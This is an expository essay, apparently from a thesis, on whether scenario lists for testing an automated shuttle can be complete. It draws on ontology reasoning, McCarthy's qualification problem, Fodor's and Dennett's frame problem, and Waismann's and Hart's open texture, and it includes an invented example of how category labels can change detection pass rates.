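Engineers can also ask whether a covering statement follows from axioms they already have. This is one of the seven kinds of query for which Westhofen and colleagues designed their ontology. They start from factors associated with increased danger, such as an occluded pedestrian, and define for each factor the class of scenarios in which it occurs. The completeness query is whether

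Scenario ⊑ S₁ ⊔ S₂ ⊔ … ⊔ Sₙ

follows, where S₁ to Sₙ are these classes. Their example asks whether a division into left-turn and right-turn manoeuvres is complete. (Their evaluation on drone recordings concentrated on other queries, about individual scenarios and road users.)

A reasoner can test whether a list of n scenario classes is complete by looking for a counterexample. Baader and Nutt give the general rule that C ⊑ D holds exactly when nothing could be both C and not D. So the reasoner tries to construct a model containing a scenario that belongs to none of the n classes. If the only classes are left and right turns, it will succeed unless an axiom rules out driving straight on. The open-world assumption makes this test strict because a case counts as possible until an axiom excludes it, even if nobody has named it, so engineers can't get a verdict of completeness merely by forgetting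 something.

There are also easy ways for them to make the covering statement follow. If they add it as an axiom, it follows trivially. If they define a road user as anything that is a pedestrian, cyclist, car or lorry, it follows from the definition, but the horse and rider are no longer road users. If they add a class for everything else, it follows from logic alone. The query is more informative when the covering statement follows from several independent axioms, because this shows that their beliefs about manoeuvres fit the way they have divided up the scenarios. If the statement doesn't follow, they have found a gap relative to their own beliefs, which is worth knowing before testing begins.

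This reasoning does not compare the axioms with a real street. Krötzsch and colleagues explain that there is no formal relationship between the symbols in an ontology and the things they stand for, and that the intended meaning of a name has no influence on what follows from the axioms. If the engineers replaced "Pedestrian" with "Teapot" throughout the file, the reasoner would return the same answers with the new word in them. They also give a covering axiom that can lead to a false conclusion without causing a contradiction. It puts every individual in the class Male or the class Female, which may suit an ontology of families. If somebody adds a computer, the reasoner will infer that it is male or female.

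Even a true covering axiom would be of limited use for safety, because it makes a classification exhaustive without making its descriptions sufficient.

### Completeness against a baseline

If logic can't compare an ontology with the world, engineers need something else to compare it with. Cui, Dicheva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Enhancing Scenario-based Testing for Automated Driving Systems* that nothing suitable currently exists. They write that without a baseline ontology, nobody can claim under the open-world assumption that an ontology is complete or covers enough elements.

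As a stand-in they used ISO 34504, an international standard for categorising test scenarios. They had ChatGPT extract 495 distinct concepts from it, and two people checked the result. They then used a language model to turn each of these concepts, and each concept in three ontologies, into a vector of 3,072 numbers. The ontologies were A.U.T.O., by Westhofen and colleagues; OpenXOntology, from the industry standards body ASAM; and their own. They counted two concepts as aligned if the cosine similarity of their vectors, a measure of how nearly the vectors point in the same direction, was above 0.85.

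| Ontology | Concepts | Properties | Concepts aligned with ISO 34504 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.U.T.O. | 284 | 188 | 10 |
| OpenXOntology | 346 | 98 | 51 |
| Cui and colleagues | 240 | 38 | 39 |

These numbers are weak evidence about what the ontologies can describe, even though they look very low against 495. The method compares concepts one at a time, so it may not count what an ontology expresses by combining simpler terms. This may partly explain why A.U.T.O., which has by far the most properties, comes last.

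A.U.T.O. did much better in the review by Zipfl and colleagues, who also aimed to evaluate completeness. They used a checklist of broad categories, such as road markings, traffic rules and signs, and found that A.U.T.O. can represent every category except road condition. Cui and colleagues reasonably consider such a checklist too coarse. Still, the same ontology ranks joint first of 19 by this checklist and last of three by the other measure, so a completeness score depends heavily on the baseline.

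They are right that, unless a catch-all class makes a list logically exhaustive, an ontology can be complete only relative to something outside it. Calling it complete without specifying that reference conveys very little. But this doesn't depend on the open-world assumption. An ontology with closed-world semantics needs an outside reference just as much, and is arguably more dangerous without one, because it treats whatever is missing as false.

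Engineers can also use recorded traffic or accident reports as the reference for their vocabulary, since these at least contain things that nobody chose to put there. A baseline ontology is itself a finite list that people wrote, so one can also ask whether it is complete. An ontology that matched all 495 concepts in ISO 34504 would fully cover the standard, but it would share any omissions the standard's committee had made.

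### Two meanings of "open world"

Engineers often use "open" in a different sense from Reiter's rule. When Westhofen and colleagues call urban traffic open, they mean that it is an open context, which is a claim about cities that could be false. The open-world assumption is not a claim about anything outside the record.

A system can use the open-world assumption without describing an open world, and vice versa. An engineer could describe a chessboard under the open-world assumption, even though no new kind of piece will ever appear. The reasoner would then not infer that a square is empty just because the record mentions no piece on it. A city could keep its register of road users in a closed-world database while its residents started riding electric scooters. Westhofen and colleagues suggest that the open-world assumption mitigates the problem of incomplete knowledge about an open context.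 It does prevent some false conclusions about unrecorded facts, but somebody still has to notice and name a new kind of vehicle when it appears.

The argument "the world is open, so no ontology can be complete" therefore works only if "open" has the engineers' meaning and evidence about traffic supports it. Reiter's airline can treat its timetable as complete because it decides which flights exist, but the shuttle's engineers don't decide what people will carry across the street.

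## Why the conditions for safe action resist listing: the qualification and frame problems

Artificial intelligence researchers encountered the problem of missing conditions long before anyone wrote test lists for driverless vehicles. From about 1960, some of them wanted programs to choose actions by logical deduction. This required them to write down the conditions for each action to succeed, but they could always think of another one to add.

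### Oars, rowlocks and sea monsters

In *Circumscription* (1980), the computer scientist John McCarthy calls this the qualification problem. His example is a rowboat, which will get people across a river only if it has oars and rowlocks, none of them is broken, and they fit each other. Someone who keeps adding such qualifications soon has a rule that is almost impossible to apply, and anybody can still think of a requirement it omits.

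The shuttle's engineers need a rule of the same form:

C₁ ∧ C₂ ∧ … ∧ Cₙ → the shuttle stops in time,

where ∧ means "and" and each C is a condition, such as "the road is dry" or "the pedestrian is at walking pace". The rule is true only if the conditions exclude everything that could defeat the shuttle, including spilled diesel and large mirrors. If the engineers omit one, two situations can meet all n conditions and still end differently, which is how a description fails to be sufficient. Adding a dimension to a list is a way of recording whether some condition holds. The qualification problem is therefore the closest ancestor of the worry that a list of scenarios lacks a dimension.

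McCarthy uses an old puzzle to show how hard the problem is. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that seats two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. A solver proposes walking upstream to a bridge, which the puzzle neither mentions nor rules out. When the questioner excludes bridges, the solver proposes a helicopter, and then a winged horse. When told the intended answer, he objects that the boat might leak or have no oars, and then that a sea monster might swallow it. McCarthy calls this solver an inventive dunce, and thinks it would be cheating to add to the puzzle that nothing can go wrong with the boat, since people solve it without being told that.

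A critic of a scenario list may run out of missing factors to name, but the dunce never does. This doesn't show that the missing conditions matter much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one unlisted condition spoils 1 crossing in 1,000, the next 1 in 2,000, the next 1 in 4,000, and so on without end. Together they spoil at most 1 crossing in 500. Once the ten most common are on the list, the infinitely many others together spoil at most about 1 in 512,000. So a finite list can be complete in probability even if the supply of conditions is endless. Whether obstacles become rare this quickly on a real street depends on the street, and nobody can find out by imagining more obstacles.

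McCarthy doubted that probabilities would help. He argued that people settle on the normal reading of the puzzle before they have set up a space of possibilities to which probabilities could apply. This is a good objection to estimating risks one at a time, because an engineer can't assign a probability to a risk she has never thought of. It is a weaker objection to estimating the total probability of everything unlisted, which doesn't require her to name any of it.

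### Painting and moving

The frame problem concerns what an action leaves unchanged. McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described it in 1969, and *The Frame Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains it with two rules:

- After Paint(x, c), the colour of x is c.
- After Move(x, p), the position of x is p.

Suppose a program has one rule for how painting changes an object's colour and another for how moving changes its position. Object A is red and stands in the house. Someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. A person would conclude that A is now blue and in the garden, but only its new position follows from the rules, because they don't specify whether moving an object changes its colour. To derive the colour, a programmer has to add a "frame axiom" stating that an object keeps its colour when it moves. A second frame axiom must state that an object keeps its position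 when someone paints it.

With M actions and N properties, there are M × N pairs of an action and a property. Most actions leave most properties alone, so the programmer needs almost M × N frame axioms. If there are 20 actions and 500 properties, and each action changes five properties, she has to write 100 rules about what changes and 9,900 about what stays the same.

It would be far shorter to write one general rule, that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. Researchers call this the common sense law of inertia. Classical logic can't express it because classical logic is monotonic, meaning that adding premises never invalidates a conclusion. But the law of inertia has exceptions that nobody has thought of yet. Someone may later point out that an object changes colour when it is moved into a pot of paint, and this new premise would have to cancel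 the program's earlier conclusion that the object kept its colour.

The shuttle's actions also have side effects. Braking hard for a pedestrian can throw a standing passenger to the floor, and none of the five dimensions on the engineers' list describes the passengers.

### How defaults work

Researchers responded by developing non-monotonic forms of reasoning, in which a new premise can cancel an old conclusion. McCarthy's own proposal, circumscription, is a rule for conjecturing that the things which provably have a property are the only things that have it. Let A(P) be a sentence that says something about a property P. To circumscribe P in A is to assume, for every property Φ that the language can express,

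[A(Φ) ∧ ∀x(Φ(x) → P(x))] → ∀x(P(x) → Φ(x)).

In words, if Φ meets every requirement that A places on P, and everything with Φ also has P, then nothing has P without having Φ. Suppose A contains only the statements that a, b and c are blocks, and take Φ to be "is a, b or c". Both conditions hold, so a, b and c are the only blocks. If somebody adds that d is a block, Φ no longer meets the requirements and the conclusion no longer follows. Unlike the closed-world assumption, circumscription can also handle a record that contains only the statement that a or b is a block. It yields the conjecture that exactly one of them is.

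McCarthy applies the rule to the qualification problem by treating obstacles as things in their own right. One axiom states that moving a block onto another succeeds unless something prevents it. Further axioms name what can prevent it: one of the objects isn't a block, something is on top of one of them, or the block to be moved is too heavy. By circumscribing "prevents", the program conjectures that these are the only obstacles. If it finds none of them, it concludes that the move will succeed.

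The best-known difficulty with defaults is the Yale shooting problem. Fred is alive, and somebody loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at him. The program assumes by default that living creatures stay alive and that loaded guns stay loaded. It can infer either that Fred dies, which breaks the first default, or that the gun came unloaded during the wait, which breaks the second. A program that only minimizes the number of broken defaults has no basis for choosing the sensible conclusion, that Fred dies. *Frame Problem* (Lormand, 1998) describes two repairs. Some researchers enforce the default about the gun because the wait comes before the shot. Others enforce it because the shot is a reason to infer that Fred died, while the program has no reason to infer that the gun came unloaded.

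Several approaches now handle such cases, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts the technical frame problem as more or less solved. A programmer no longer has to write 9,900 axioms about what stays the same, and a program can act without first ruling out every possible obstacle. But a default only permits a conclusion while leaving the exceptions unlisted. McCarthy says explicitly that the conclusion is correct only if the reasoner has taken all the relevant facts into account. Reiter's later solution, which stays within classical logic, needs a similar assumption. Lormand explains that it avoids most of the frame axioms by assuming, for example, that all possible causes of a certain kind of effect are known, which he considers implausibly bold.

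The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Cognitive Wheels*, makes the same point about the phrase "other things being equal". People use it to avoid saying which other things they mean, and anyone who could say wouldn't need the phrase. The shuttle's engineers use it whenever they conclude from a passed test that the shuttle will stop for pedestrians, other things being equal. They may well be right to rely on it, but they can't offer it as evidence that their list is complete, because they already assume the list is complete when they use it.

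Another reason for caution about defaults where safety is at stake is that the mere possibility of danger can make an action unsafe. McCarthy considers someone who wants to cross a railway track. She should take the bridge because a train might be coming, but she shouldn't conclude that there is a train, or she would think she had missed the one she came to catch. McCarthy concedes that circumscription doesn't deal with possibility directly and may not handle this case satisfactorily. He also thinks the result of a circumscription should be treated differently in puzzles and in life. Puzzle setters follow a convention that nothing exists beyond what the puzzle mentions or implies, but a person who met the six travellers on a real river bank would treat "there is no bridge" as a hypothesis and might go and look.

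### A robot, a battery and a bomb

Philosophers adopted the name "frame problem" for the wider problem of how a reasoner works out which facts matter. Some AI researchers objected, including Hayes, who said that the philosopher Jerry Fodor "doesn't know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas" (quoted in Sperber and Wilson, 1996, *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*). The wider problem is the one that bears on scenario lists.

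Dennett introduces the frame problem with three imaginary robots. The first learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so the robot pulls the wagon out. It knew the bomb was on the wagon too, but didn't work out that the bomb would come along. Its designers build a second robot that deduces the side effects of its plans. The bomb explodes when this robot has just proved that pulling the wagon out won't change the colour of the walls. They teach the third robot to tell relevant side effects from irrelevant ones, but the bomb goes off while it is still outside the room, putting thousands of irrelevant ones on a list of things to ignore.

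Fodor thought that no robot of this kind could avoid such failures in general. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To judge rationally what an action will lead to, a reasoner must take account of the facts that are relevant to it.
2. Any fact could turn out to be relevant, so nobody can set the limits of relevance in advance.
3. No reasoner can examine every fact it knows each time it acts.
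4. The reasoner therefore needs a way of finding the relevant facts that is neither a fixed limit nor an exhaustive search, and nobody knows how to program one.

This argument depends on the claim that any fact could be relevant. Fodor (1985), in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, contrasts perception, which uses only a restricted stock of information, with thinking, which can combine information from very different domains. He compares thinking to scientific discovery. Chow (2013), in *What's the Problem with the Frame Problem?*, gives an everyday example. Tonight's football result bears on whether there is beer in a friend's fridge if the friend drinks too much whenever his team wins, though the two seem unrelated. The same result might affect how many people wander into the road in front of the shuttle that evening.

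These examples make the claim plausible, but they show only that, for any list, some factor outside it could matter, meaning that it would under suitable circumstances. It doesn't follow that, for any list, some factor outside it does matter for this shuttle on this loop. If the town has no football team, the list can leave out football results. Physics and the shuttle's sensors narrow what can matter much further. Fodor's premise supports the conclusion that nobody can certify a list by reflection alone, before finding out what the town is like. It leaves open whether some finite list would be good enough.

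### Which properties count

Fodor also attacked the law of inertia by asking what it means to say that most properties stay the same. He called something a "fridgeon" at time t if and only if it is a particle at t and his fridge is on at t. When he switches the fridge off, every particle in the universe stops being a fridgeon, so a trivial action changes an astronomical number of things if such properties count. A programmer can state this effect in one line, so the example poses no problem for the logic. Fodor argued that the law of inertia holds only for a suitable choice of properties, and that somebody has to justify the choice.

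The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this with the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about induction. Goodman's predicate "grue" applies to green things before a certain time t and to blue things after it. Every green emerald examined before t is also grue. The evidence therefore seems to support "all emeralds are grue" and "all emeralds are green" equally well, though they differ about emeralds after t. Nothing in the observations favours green as the predicate to generalise.

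Test results raise the same difficulty in a less artificial form. Every volunteer who walked in front of the shuttle was a pedestrian whose body the camera could see, so the passed tests fit "the shuttle stops for pedestrians" and "the shuttle stops for pedestrians whose bodies the camera can see" equally well. The engineers drew the first conclusion because their list had a word for pedestrians and none for visible bodies. McCarthy noticed that circumscription has the same weakness, because its conclusions depend on which predicates a person uses to state the facts. He compares choosing predicates to choosing a coordinate system.

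Fridgeons themselves do not make a scenario list incomplete. Whether Fodor's fridge is on makes no difference to the probability that the shuttle hits someone, so a sufficient description can ignore it. Sperber and Wilson explain that nobody bothers with such concepts because nothing further follows once you have inferred that a particle is a fridgeon. If you learn that some food is refrigerated, you can infer that it will keep longer and taste different, because there is a causal theory of refrigeration and none of fridgeons. They admit that a bad theory, such as astrology, can also support many inferences.

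Engineers have causal theories of light, friction and braking, which let them discard fridgeons and most other invented properties without testing them. The man with the mirror raises the opposite problem, because his mirror is an ordinary causal factor that is missing from the list. Anyone who knows some optics can explain why the mirror matters once someone has mentioned it, but that knowledge didn't lead anyone to think of it beforehand.

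### Contexts within contexts

An obvious response to Fodor is to define relevance by context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a robot that takes a cup out of a cupboard. The fact that the cup can now be filled matters if the robot is making tea, while the fact that the shelf under the cup is now exposed matters if it is cleaning the cupboard. A programmer could write down which facts are relevant in each context.

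Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, replied that this leads to a regress. If the program can recognise a context only by its relevant features, it needs a broader context to determine which features are relevant, and so on. Suppose the shuttle's engineers decide that small children matter more outside a school at closing time. They define that context by the school's location and the time of day. But the school closes early on the last day of term, so the date also matters. Which dates matter depends on the school calendar, which can change if snow closes the school.

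Dreyfus's regress is less damaging than it looks, because it arises only if the program must recognise each context by features that a broader context has picked out. Chow suggests that a simple procedure could instead identify a type of situation from a few local cues, without needing a further context, though it would sometimes be wrong. A rule based only on the time of day stops the regress in this way. It spares the engineers an endless task, but it fails on the last day of term, and they don't know how many other errors it will make.

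### Good enough for dinner

Many of Fodor's critics reject the standard of rationality in his first premise. Sperber and Wilson imagine someone planning a dinner for Granny who chooses osso bucco, because Granny likes Italian food and raves about a restaurant that specialises in the dish. The cook doesn't recall that Granny once complained about the quality of veal these days, but it was still reasonable to stop searching memory before finding this more relevant fact. On their account, a sensible person weighs the benefit of considering a fact against the effort, starting with whatever is most noticeable and easiest to recall and continuing as long as the effort seems worthwhile. They accept that someone who thinks this way will abandon some promising lines of thought too early. *Frame Problems, Fodor's Challenge, and Practical Reason* also rejects Fodor's standard, because nobody could meet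 it.

Fodor replies that any such procedure puts a boundary around what the reasoner considers, and that pointing to human limitations doesn't explain where the boundary should go. Chow defends a version of this answer by separating two problems. The computational problem is how a reasoner can keep the amount it considers manageable, and the epistemological problem is how it knows that what it considers is relevant. A reasoner could solve the first by consulting only the top three items on its grocery list, whatever the task, but those items would nearly always be useless.

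A search engine can, in a fraction of a second, find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, but someone must first suspect that bananas and mandolins matter. Similarly, the engineers could search a database of a million accident reports for the word "mirror" almost instantly, but only if they thought to look for it.

Fodor assumed that people somehow solve the epistemological problem, and concluded that the mind can't be an ordinary kind of computer. Chow thinks that people don't solve it and rarely try. Their knowledge is organised well enough that quick methods usually turn up something helpful, just as it is faster to find a novel in a well-ordered bookcase. Chow's seems the better account of everyday thought, but it is less reassuring for people who write safety lists. It implies that a list seems complete to them only because they can't find anything to add using their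 quick methods.

Other critics blame the frame problem on reasoning over stored sentences. In situated robotics, pioneered by Rodney Brooks, a robot responds fairly directly to its surroundings instead of consulting a large internal description of them. The logical frame problem doesn't come up in designing a robot that has no database of facts to update. The philosopher Michael Wheeler considers this the right direction. Dreyfus agreed only in part, because Brooks's robots responded to fixed features of their environment and couldn't follow changes in what those features meant.

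Much of this reply could apply to the shuttle. Its perception comes from training rather than a stock of sentences, so it might respond well to things its engineers never put into words. But even if the shuttle needs no list to drive, its engineers still need a list of test scenarios to say what they have tested. That list is an explicit description in a finite vocabulary, which is what situated robotics set out to do without.

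### A designer with years to write the list

Dennett's second robot failed because it had only a few minutes and began by considering the colour of the walls. A team of engineers has years, so it can reject the colour of the walls as irrelevant and go on to the next ten thousand candidates. The computational half of the problem is therefore much less serious for a design team than for a robot.

Chow raises the epistemological half of the frame problem about designers in particular. When defenders of quick methods point to programs that use them successfully, he replies that the programmers had already determined what was relevant to the task, which leaves open how they did so. Fodor, whom he quotes, called the programmer's choice of properties "unsystematic and unprincipled". This is too harsh for a modern design team, which works from standards, accident records and hazard analyses, but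 these sources also reflect what somebody thought worth recording.

In some ways Fodor's argument suits designers better than the individual minds he aimed it at. Carruthers, in *On Fodor's Problem*, complains that Fodor models private thought on science, which is public and social, relies on written records, and changes over months or centuries. *So How Does the Mind Work* similarly objects that Fodor credits common sense with what the scientific community took millennia to accomplish. Both objections are fair for one person's everyday reasoning, but a design team works in public documents over many years, with many people checking one another. Sperber and Wilson allow that lasting collective projects can come closer to the kind of rationality Fodor had in mind.

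The team can therefore find many more relevant factors than one person could, and it is reasonable to expect it to. It also can't excuse an oversight as the cook can, because the cook's oversight about veal only spoils a dinner. Chow says that people need to worry about missing something relevant only in high-stakes reasoning, such as science and philosophy. Deciding whether a vehicle may drive itself through a town is surely high-stakes too. Chow adds that science needs teams working for long periods and still gets some things wrong.

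Designers also have to plan for situations they can't see, and more time doesn't remove that disadvantage. A person on the spot only has to work out what matters in the one situation in front of her. A woman waiting at the bus stop sees the man with the mirror and understands at once that a driver might not notice him. She doesn't need a list that includes mirrors. The engineers have to anticipate him, along with everyone else who might cross that street, from an office months or years earlier.

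Dennett discusses a similar approach in AI, in which researchers gave programs "scripts", descriptions of typical situations with their normal features and expected variations. He calls this an attempt to solve the likely frame problems in advance. The programs did well when the world matched their scripts but often couldn't recover when it didn't. The designers then added a provision for the case that had gone wrong, which he describes as a bet on what will happen in future. People also rely on stereotypes, but they notice when their expectations fail, check their progress as they go, and have a deeper understanding to fall back on. The seriousness of a gap in the engineers' list depends partly on how much of this the shuttle can do. If it can detect that a scene is strange and slow down, the engineers have less need to foresee each strange scene.

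So a list of dimensions may still suffice, despite the qualification and frame problems. Of the endless possible conditions, only a few may matter on a given street, and the engineers may have found them. But the two problems undermine any claim to know this from the list itself, from nobody being able to think of anything else, or from a default that treats unlisted obstacles as absent. The engineers would need evidence about the street and the shuttle to support the claim.

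They can also reduce what they need to know. McCarthy's travellers could take life jackets, which would help if the boat leaked, capsized, or sank for a reason nobody had listed. The engineers could limit the shuttle to walking pace on the straight street and fit a soft bumper that stops it on contact. The shuttle would still fail to recognise the man behind the mirror, but it would be much less likely to injure him. The risks within that cell would then be more similar, so the same five dimensions would come closer to describing it sufficiently.

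## Open texture: categories that unforeseen cases leave undecided

Even if the shuttle's engineers found every dimension that affects its risk, including whether a pedestrian is carrying a mirror, some of the values on those dimensions would still be ordinary words, such as "pedestrian", "vehicle" and "road". Somebody would have to decide which word applies to each thing the shuttle meets. In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued that no definition of such a word, however careful, covers every possible case.

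### A cat that grows

Waismann had belonged to the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers who held that a statement is meaningful only if experience can verify it. In his paper "Verifiability" he attacked a crude form of this doctrine by asking how he could verify "There is a cat next door". He could open the door, see the cat, pat it and make it purr. But the creature might later grow to a gigantic size, or come back to life after dying. The established use of "cat" would not settle whether to call it a new species or a cat with extraordinary properties.

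Waismann thought that even "gold" had open texture, although chemists could identify gold precisely by its spectrum. Someone might discover a substance that looked like gold and passed every chemical test for it, but gave off a new sort of radiation. In another of his examples, which Thornton (2023) recounts in *Closing In on Open Texture*, a friend across the room vanishes as Waismann goes to shake his hand, then reappears seconds later. J. L. Austin gave a similar example at about the same time, a goldfinch that explodes or quotes Mrs Woolf. Austin thought that we wouldn't know what to say, and that we wouldn't conclude we had been wrong to call it a goldfinch.

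Waismann's German name for this feature of concepts means "porosity", and a colleague suggested the English term "open texture". In *Open Texture and Analyticity*, Shapiro and Roberts (2019) define a predicate P as having open texture if there could be an object a such that neither the established use of P nor any fact about the world determines whether P applies to a.

*Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts* (Ogleznev, 2022) sets out the argument in two steps. We can't verify a statement conclusively because the definitions of its terms are incomplete, and the definitions are incomplete because no description of a real thing is ever finished. Waismann contrasts this with geometry, where the lengths of a triangle's three sides describe it completely. We can always add another detail to a description of a hand or a cat, and any new detail might make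 it doubtful whether the word still applies.

A cell in the engineers' file is like the triangle, because it has a value on each dimension and no other properties. The man on the street, like the cat, also has properties that those dimensions leave out.

One objection is that science can close some of these gaps. Chemists now define gold by its atomic number, and many philosophers, following Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, hold that "gold" always referred to whatever has that underlying nature. If so, the odd substance either is gold or isn't, and further research would settle the matter. Shapiro and Roberts take no side on this, but find it intuitive that words for artefacts, such as "car", have open texture. The objection offers little help with a scenario list, because "pedestrian" groups people by how they are travelling, not by an underlying nature that scientists could discover.

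Waismann anticipated the complaint that his strange cases never happen, and replied that "they might happen, and that is enough". This is a good answer to someone who claims conclusive verification, but an argument about safety needs more. A shuttle's engineers can ignore the possibility that a goldfinch will explode. Open texture matters to them only if undecided cases turn up on real streets and the choice of word then makes a difference.

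### Vague, ambiguous and open

A vague word has borderline cases that people already know about. The usual example is "heap", which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces back to the ancient Greeks. Nobody can say which grain's removal makes a heap stop being one. People can remedy vagueness by drawing a line. Shapiro and Roberts suggest that people could agree to call a man tall if his height is at least 1.835 metres. The shuttle's engineers did the same with "walking pace" when they set its upper limit at 7 km/h.

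Open texture has no such remedy, since nobody knows in advance where the doubt will arise. Waismann described open texture as something like the possibility of vagueness. Ogleznev adds that this doesn't make open texture a kind of vagueness, any more than being able to make a mistake is itself a kind of mistake.

An ambiguous word has two or more established meanings. "Pedestrian crossing" in a scenario database might mean a place with white stripes or someone walking across the road. The engineers need only specify which they meant.

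A word can pass from one of these conditions to another. Shapiro and Roberts quote Simon Blackburn's example of "mother", which was not vague while the woman who produced the ovum also carried the child. Once technology separated these roles, there was no right answer to which woman was the "real" mother. People can decide such a case either way, let the word acquire a second meaning, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother". Shapiro and Roberts suggest that open texture often appears when something everyone had taken for granted about a word stops being true. For example, people who wrote traffic categories took it for granted that someone standing upright, with no seat or handlebars, would be moving at about walking pace, which stopped being true when powered boards appeared.

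### Vehicles in the park

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made open texture famous with the example of a rule against taking vehicles into a park, in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958). The rule plainly forbids a car, but Hart asks whether it also forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. He distinguishes a core of settled meaning from a "penumbra" of debatable cases. Cases don't come already classified, so in the penumbra someone has to take responsibility for deciding whether the word applies.

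Hart later explained why a more detailed rule wouldn't solve the problem. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his 1961 book *The Concept of Law*, he imagines a world with a finite number of features, whose people know every feature and every possible combination. Lawmakers there could provide for every possibility in advance. The shuttle's original list describes such a world, with five features and 1,080 combinations.

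Hart argues that lawmakers don't know which combinations of circumstances will arise, so their aims are partly unsettled. When they banned vehicles from the park, they decided that peace there was worth excluding cars, but not whether it was worth excluding a child's electric toy car, because they hadn't thought of one.

It is debatable whether this is Waismann's idea. Thornton argues that Hart borrowed the name for a different phenomenon, closer to ordinary vagueness in the law. Ogleznev likewise notes that roller skates and toy cars are fringe cases that people already know about, unlike cats that suddenly become enormous. The difference matters for scenario lists because the engineers can find most cases of Hart's sort by walking round the town and can settle them before testing starts, but they can't do that with cases nobody has yet imagined.

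Lon Fuller replied to Hart in the same volume of the *Harvard Law Review* with *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (Fuller, 1958). He imagines that some residents want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial, and asks whether the truck falls in the core or the penumbra. Schauer (2008) explains in *Vehicles in the Park* that Fuller was challenging Hart's idea of the core, since the truck is plainly a vehicle in ordinary talk, yet it is far from clear that the rule should exclude it.

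Fuller's second example is a law against sleeping in railway stations. One man, waiting at 3 a.m. for a delayed train, is asleep sitting upright and snoring gently. Another has settled down with a blanket and pillow, but the police arrest him before he falls asleep. Fuller suggests that a judge could faithfully apply the law by fining the second man and releasing the first, even though only the first slept, because the law is aimed at people who use the station as a bedroom. In his view, the purpose of a rule settles such cases, rather than the meaning of a single word.

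Fuller's point also applies to test lists. Engineers include a cell for pedestrians because people on foot need a certain kind of protection from the shuttle, not because of what the word "pedestrian" means. But a purpose can also be unsettled, which is Hart's second handicap. Fuller remarks that a noisy car must stay out of the park whether the rule is there to preserve quiet or to protect people strolling. A silent electric car wouldn't disturb the quiet but could still endanger people strolling, so somebody would have to choose between the two purposes.

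### Who counts as a pedestrian

The choice of label can decide whether a system passes its tests. Suppose the engineers check the shuttle's perception software against recordings from its loop, in which annotators have labeled every road user. The software counts as detecting a road user if it reports something at the right place early enough for the shuttle to stop. The engineers require a detection rate of at least 98% for pedestrians and cyclists separately. All numbers here are invented.

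| People in the recordings | Number | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Walking, in ordinary clothes | 1,000 | 990 |
| Riding a bicycle | 400 | 392 |
| Pushing a bicycle | 40 | 30 |
| Standing on a powered board | 50 | 30 |
| Walking in a full-body costume | 10 | 2 |

The last three groups could each take more than one label. "Other" in the next table means a class with no required detection rate.

| Pushing a bicycle | On a powered board | In a costume | Pedestrians detected | Cyclists detected |
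|---|---|---|---|---|
| cyclist | other | other | 99.0% | 95.9% |
| pedestrian | other | other | 98.1% | 98.0% |
| pedestrian | other | pedestrian | 97.3% | 98.0% |
| pedestrian | cyclist | pedestrian | 97.3% | 93.8% |
| pedestrian | pedestrian | pedestrian | 95.6% | 98.0% |

The software misses the same 56 of 1,500 people in every row, but it meets both requirements only in the second. An engineer under pressure to release the shuttle could find respectable reasons for choosing that row: people pushing bicycles are on foot, people on boards are neither on foot nor on bicycles, and the costumes don't look like people.

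Someone pushing a bicycle is a familiar borderline case, and a rule can settle it, such as counting a person as a cyclist only while riding. A powered board is a better example of open texture. Its rider stands like a pedestrian, travels at the speed of a cyclist and has a motor like a car. Engineers who wrote their categories before anyone rode such boards hadn't decided how to classify them, so studying the old definitions more closely wouldn't reveal an answer. *Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving* uses a similar case to show that a safety argument has to justify its choice of concepts, such as distinguishing a personal mobility device from a bicycle.

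The person in the costume isn't really a case of open texture. The right class is not in doubt, and an annotator who can't tell that anyone is inside is missing only a fact. No such fact would settle the label for the board. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticises Waismann for not properly separating questions of meaning from questions of knowledge, and the vanishing friend does seem to mix them. Engineers need to separate them because a better camera can help only with questions of knowledge, such as whether someone is inside the costume.

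For groups they have noticed, the engineers can easily guard against choosing labels to suit themselves. They can calculate the results under every labelling that a reasonable person might defend and require the shuttle to pass under all of them. They can also report each disputed group separately, because a detection rate of 60% for people on powered boards is alarming however those people are classified.

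A catch-all class keeps the list exhaustive however people end up using "pedestrian". But until they decide whether the word covers a new kind of thing, nobody can say which cell that thing belongs to or which of the passed tests applies to it.

### Replacing the everyday word

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap thought that people should often replace an inexact everyday concept with an exact one rather than keep asking what the old one really covers. He called this explication. The new concept may differ considerably from the old one, but should be similar enough to take its place in most uses. It should also be useful for stating general laws, and as simple as the other requirements allow. In one of his examples, zoologists replaced the everyday category "fish", which had included whales, with a narrower one about which they could say much more.

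The engineers could do the same by stipulating that a pedestrian* is a human being, outside any vehicle, whose weight rests on their own feet on the ground. A stipulation can't be wrong about ordinary usage, because it doesn't have to agree with earlier uses of the word, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. This one includes the people pushing bicycles and the people in costumes, and excludes the people on boards.

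It also clearly excludes a woman in a wheelchair, because her weight rests on wheels. A shuttle could therefore pass every test for pedestrians* without ever encountering someone like her, who can't jump out of the way. Hart warned that people who freeze a definition settle future cases "in advance, but also in the dark". In Carnap's terms, the concept is exact but not useful.

The stipulation also leaves some cases undecided, such as a man walking down the street in a powered frame that carries most of his weight through its own metal feet. Shapiro and Roberts accept that people can make a term precise enough for their purpose, but some open texture may remain, since the words in the new definition can have it too. The engineers could add that any doubtful case counts as a pedestrian*. That rule would cover the man in the frame but not the woman in the wheelchair, because her case was not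 in doubt.

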